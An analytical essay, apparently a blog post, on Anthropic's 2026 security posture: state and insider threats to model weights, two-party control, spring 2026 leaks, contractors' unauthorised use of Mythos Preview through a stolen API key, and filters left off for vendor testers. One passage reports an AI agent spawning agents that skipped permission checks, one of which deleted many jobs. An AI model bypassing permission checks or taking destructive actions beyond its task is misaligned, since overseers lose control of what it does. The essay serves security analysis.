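Anthropic's controls originally did not cover states that specifically target the company, because it expected further tests to confirm that its models "would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm." That made sense for biological weapons, since a government with its own weapons laboratory gains little from a model that mostly helps amateurs. But the reasoning gets weaker as the models improve.

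The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that by August 2026 Anthropic thought its models might significantly help the people it worries about, whom it had described in February as moderately resourced groups, such as teams with expert support, to develop new kinds of weapons. Anthropic said its models had not crossed its threshold for this danger, but it had rewritten the threshold, which now requires a model to "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts.

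Anthropic was also using an unreleased system, Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than the strongest model available to outside users. thezvi wrote that it would be extremely bad if someone stole Model 2, and objected that Anthropic was still taking only ASL-3 precautions. Keeping a model unreleased reduces misuse by customers, but may make its weights more attractive to a state that wants to steal them.

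Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only by invitation, but the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that GLM 5.3, a rival model without such restrictions, is as capable. If so, a state would gain little by stealing Mythos 5, a counterargument similar to Falcon's in 2023. The post gives no test results for this opinion, however, and the argument would not apply to Model 2 if that model is better than both.

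According to the same blog post, Anthropic said that no frontier developer could currently stop sophisticated insiders, or states using new combinations of unknown flaws. This is consistent with the outside estimate that leading companies are at roughly SL3, since RAND expects protection against leading state hackers only at SL4 and above. But RAND also expects SL3 to stop insiders, while Anthropic's ASL-3 standard does not cover the insiders best placed to steal weights. Anthropic therefore promises less protection against insiders than SL3 does, even if its controls are as good as those of an SL3 company. No outsider appears to have published a rating of Anthropic based on tests of its systems.

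Two-party control makes theft by a state harder but not unlikely, because a spy agency has the time and money to recruit an employee and wait for their next genuine request, or to take over two accounts. The most useful effect may be to make the agency take more steps, each of which gives Anthropic another chance to notice.

### Three leaks in the spring of 2026

Anthropic had three publicly known security failures in March and April 2026. None is known to have exposed model weights.

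In March, a settings error in Anthropic's website content management system exposed unpublished documents. *Leaked Anthropic AI Model Raises ‘Unprecedented’ Security Concerns* (Curry, 2026) reported that the documents described a coming model, Mythos, as the company's most capable yet and warned of its cyber risks. Requiring a second person to approve access to model weights does not address this kind of error. Requiring a second person to check any setting that makes files public might have prevented the leak, as might keeping files private by default.

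At the end of March, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its coding tool, in a release of the software. Access approval was again irrelevant, but a second person checking the contents of the finished package could have caught the mistake. SLSA-style provenance would not have helped much, because a signed record would have correctly confirmed that Anthropic made and released the package itself.

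The third failure concerned Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations. According to PointGuard AI's *A Contractor’s Keys Unlocked Anthropic’s Restricted Mythos AI Preview*, Anthropic announced the program on 7 April, and Bloomberg reported on 21 April that a small group from a private online forum had been using the model without permission. VKTR adds that the group got in on the day of the announcement. The group guessed the model's location and used access that one member had through a job at an Anthropic contractor. Fortune (2026) reports that the guess relied on information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company.

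In August, Anthropic described what may be the same event, though its account differs in some details.

| | Bloomberg's account, April | Anthropic's account, August |
|---|---|---|
| Who | A small group, one of whom worked for a contractor | A few contractors at data-labeling vendors |
| How | They guessed the model's location and used the contractor's access | They used a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key, a code that lets a program use a model |
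| How long | From 7 April until at least about 21 April | About two weeks for Mythos Preview, and several weeks for the access route as a whole |
| How it ended | The group reportedly still had access | After an outside tip in April, Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes |

The two accounts probably describe the same event. Both involve contractors, a vendor's system and the same model in the same month, and the two weeks in Anthropic's account match the time between the announcement and Bloomberg's report. The methods are also compatible, since someone with a stolen key still needs to know where to send requests. The tip may have come from Bloomberg's reporters. But neither account mentions the other. Bloomberg also reported that the group still had access, which is a little inconsistent with such quick containment unless Anthropic closed the route around the time the story appeared.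 Two separate groups could also have used the same flaw.

Anthropic said in August that nobody had taken weights, reached customers' data or breached the company's core networks, according to The Next Web. In April, it had told reporters that it had no evidence of the incident spreading beyond the vendor's system, Jungco reports in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*. PointGuard AI cites a Bloomberg report that the group used Mythos for harmless tasks such as building simple websites.

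Two-party control over weights could not have stopped the contractors, because they used the model through its normal interface. Requiring approval for each new API key might have helped if they had needed to request one, but they got theirs through a flaw. Tighter limits on which models a vendor's key could reach would have been more useful, since data labelers had no evident need for Anthropic's most dangerous model.

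Anthropic missed the problem for weeks and learned of it from outside the company, though it then acted quickly. Similar delays in detection would also weaken two-party control over weights, which works much better when a company notices intruders quickly.

According to thezvi, the greatest danger was that the contractors might have used Mythos Preview for distillation, which doesn't require the weights. Anthropic's working definition of a successful distillation attack starts at about 10,000 transcripts, or about 30 an hour over two weeks. A simple program could collect them at that rate. There is no evidence that the contractors did this.

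### What the contractor failures suggest about insiders

A longer failure on the same vendor platforms supports part of Anthropic's argument about insiders. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people whom outside vendors had hired and vetted to rate or test Claude's answers used it without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The Next Web reports that Anthropic thought a dangerous person could probably have got a job at one of these vendors. For a would-be terrorist, that would have been an easier way to get access to an unguarded model than persuading Alice to steal one.

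Anthropic reviewed the conversations afterward and found no clearly concerning misuse. It could also turn the filters back on, which it could not do for a stolen copy of the model. The filter failure lasted almost as long as the ASL-3 protections had existed, so Anthropic's claim that theft by employees added little risk was partly true because the filters were missing. Once the filters work everywhere, theft will make up a larger share of the remaining risk.

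Another incident in the August report involved an AI agent working with an employee's permissions. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the employee gave the agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources, and Anthropic was not logging that employee's use of AI. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks. Anthropic found out because one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

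The blog post does not mention whether the cluster held weights, but the incident still exposes a weakness in approving people rather than actions. If Bob approves Alice's access for the afternoon and she hands her task to an agent, the agent may be able to do whatever she can, and Bob will have approved that without considering it. Narrow commands and better logs would help more than a second approval.

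### Research findings that nobody can lock in one place

In 2023, Anthropic also wanted to protect its research, but research findings are spread across code, notes and people's memories, as RAND pointed out in a later study. A company can't require a second person to approve each use of those findings, because researchers need them for their daily work.

Bandwidth limits don't stop someone from sending out a short document, since a page of text passes through a 100-megabit-per-second connection in less than a thousandth of a second. An employee who moves to a rival company without taking any files can still remember which experiments failed, which may save the new employer months of work.

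Someone who steals a model's weights gets one finished model, which becomes outdated. Knowledge of how to train models more efficiently can be used for later models too, but only by a thief who has the computers, data and staff to train them. Weights are therefore more useful to a small criminal group, and research findings are more useful to a state or a large competitor. States and large competitors are also harder for Anthropic to stop.

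In its October 2024 plan, Anthropic said it would use several clearance levels and permissions for each role to limit who could see its training techniques and settings. RAND recommends this kind of compartmentalization. But researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different projects, so stricter limits on sharing knowledge also make it harder for a company to make discoveries. Anthropic has not published how many employees can see its most valuable findings.
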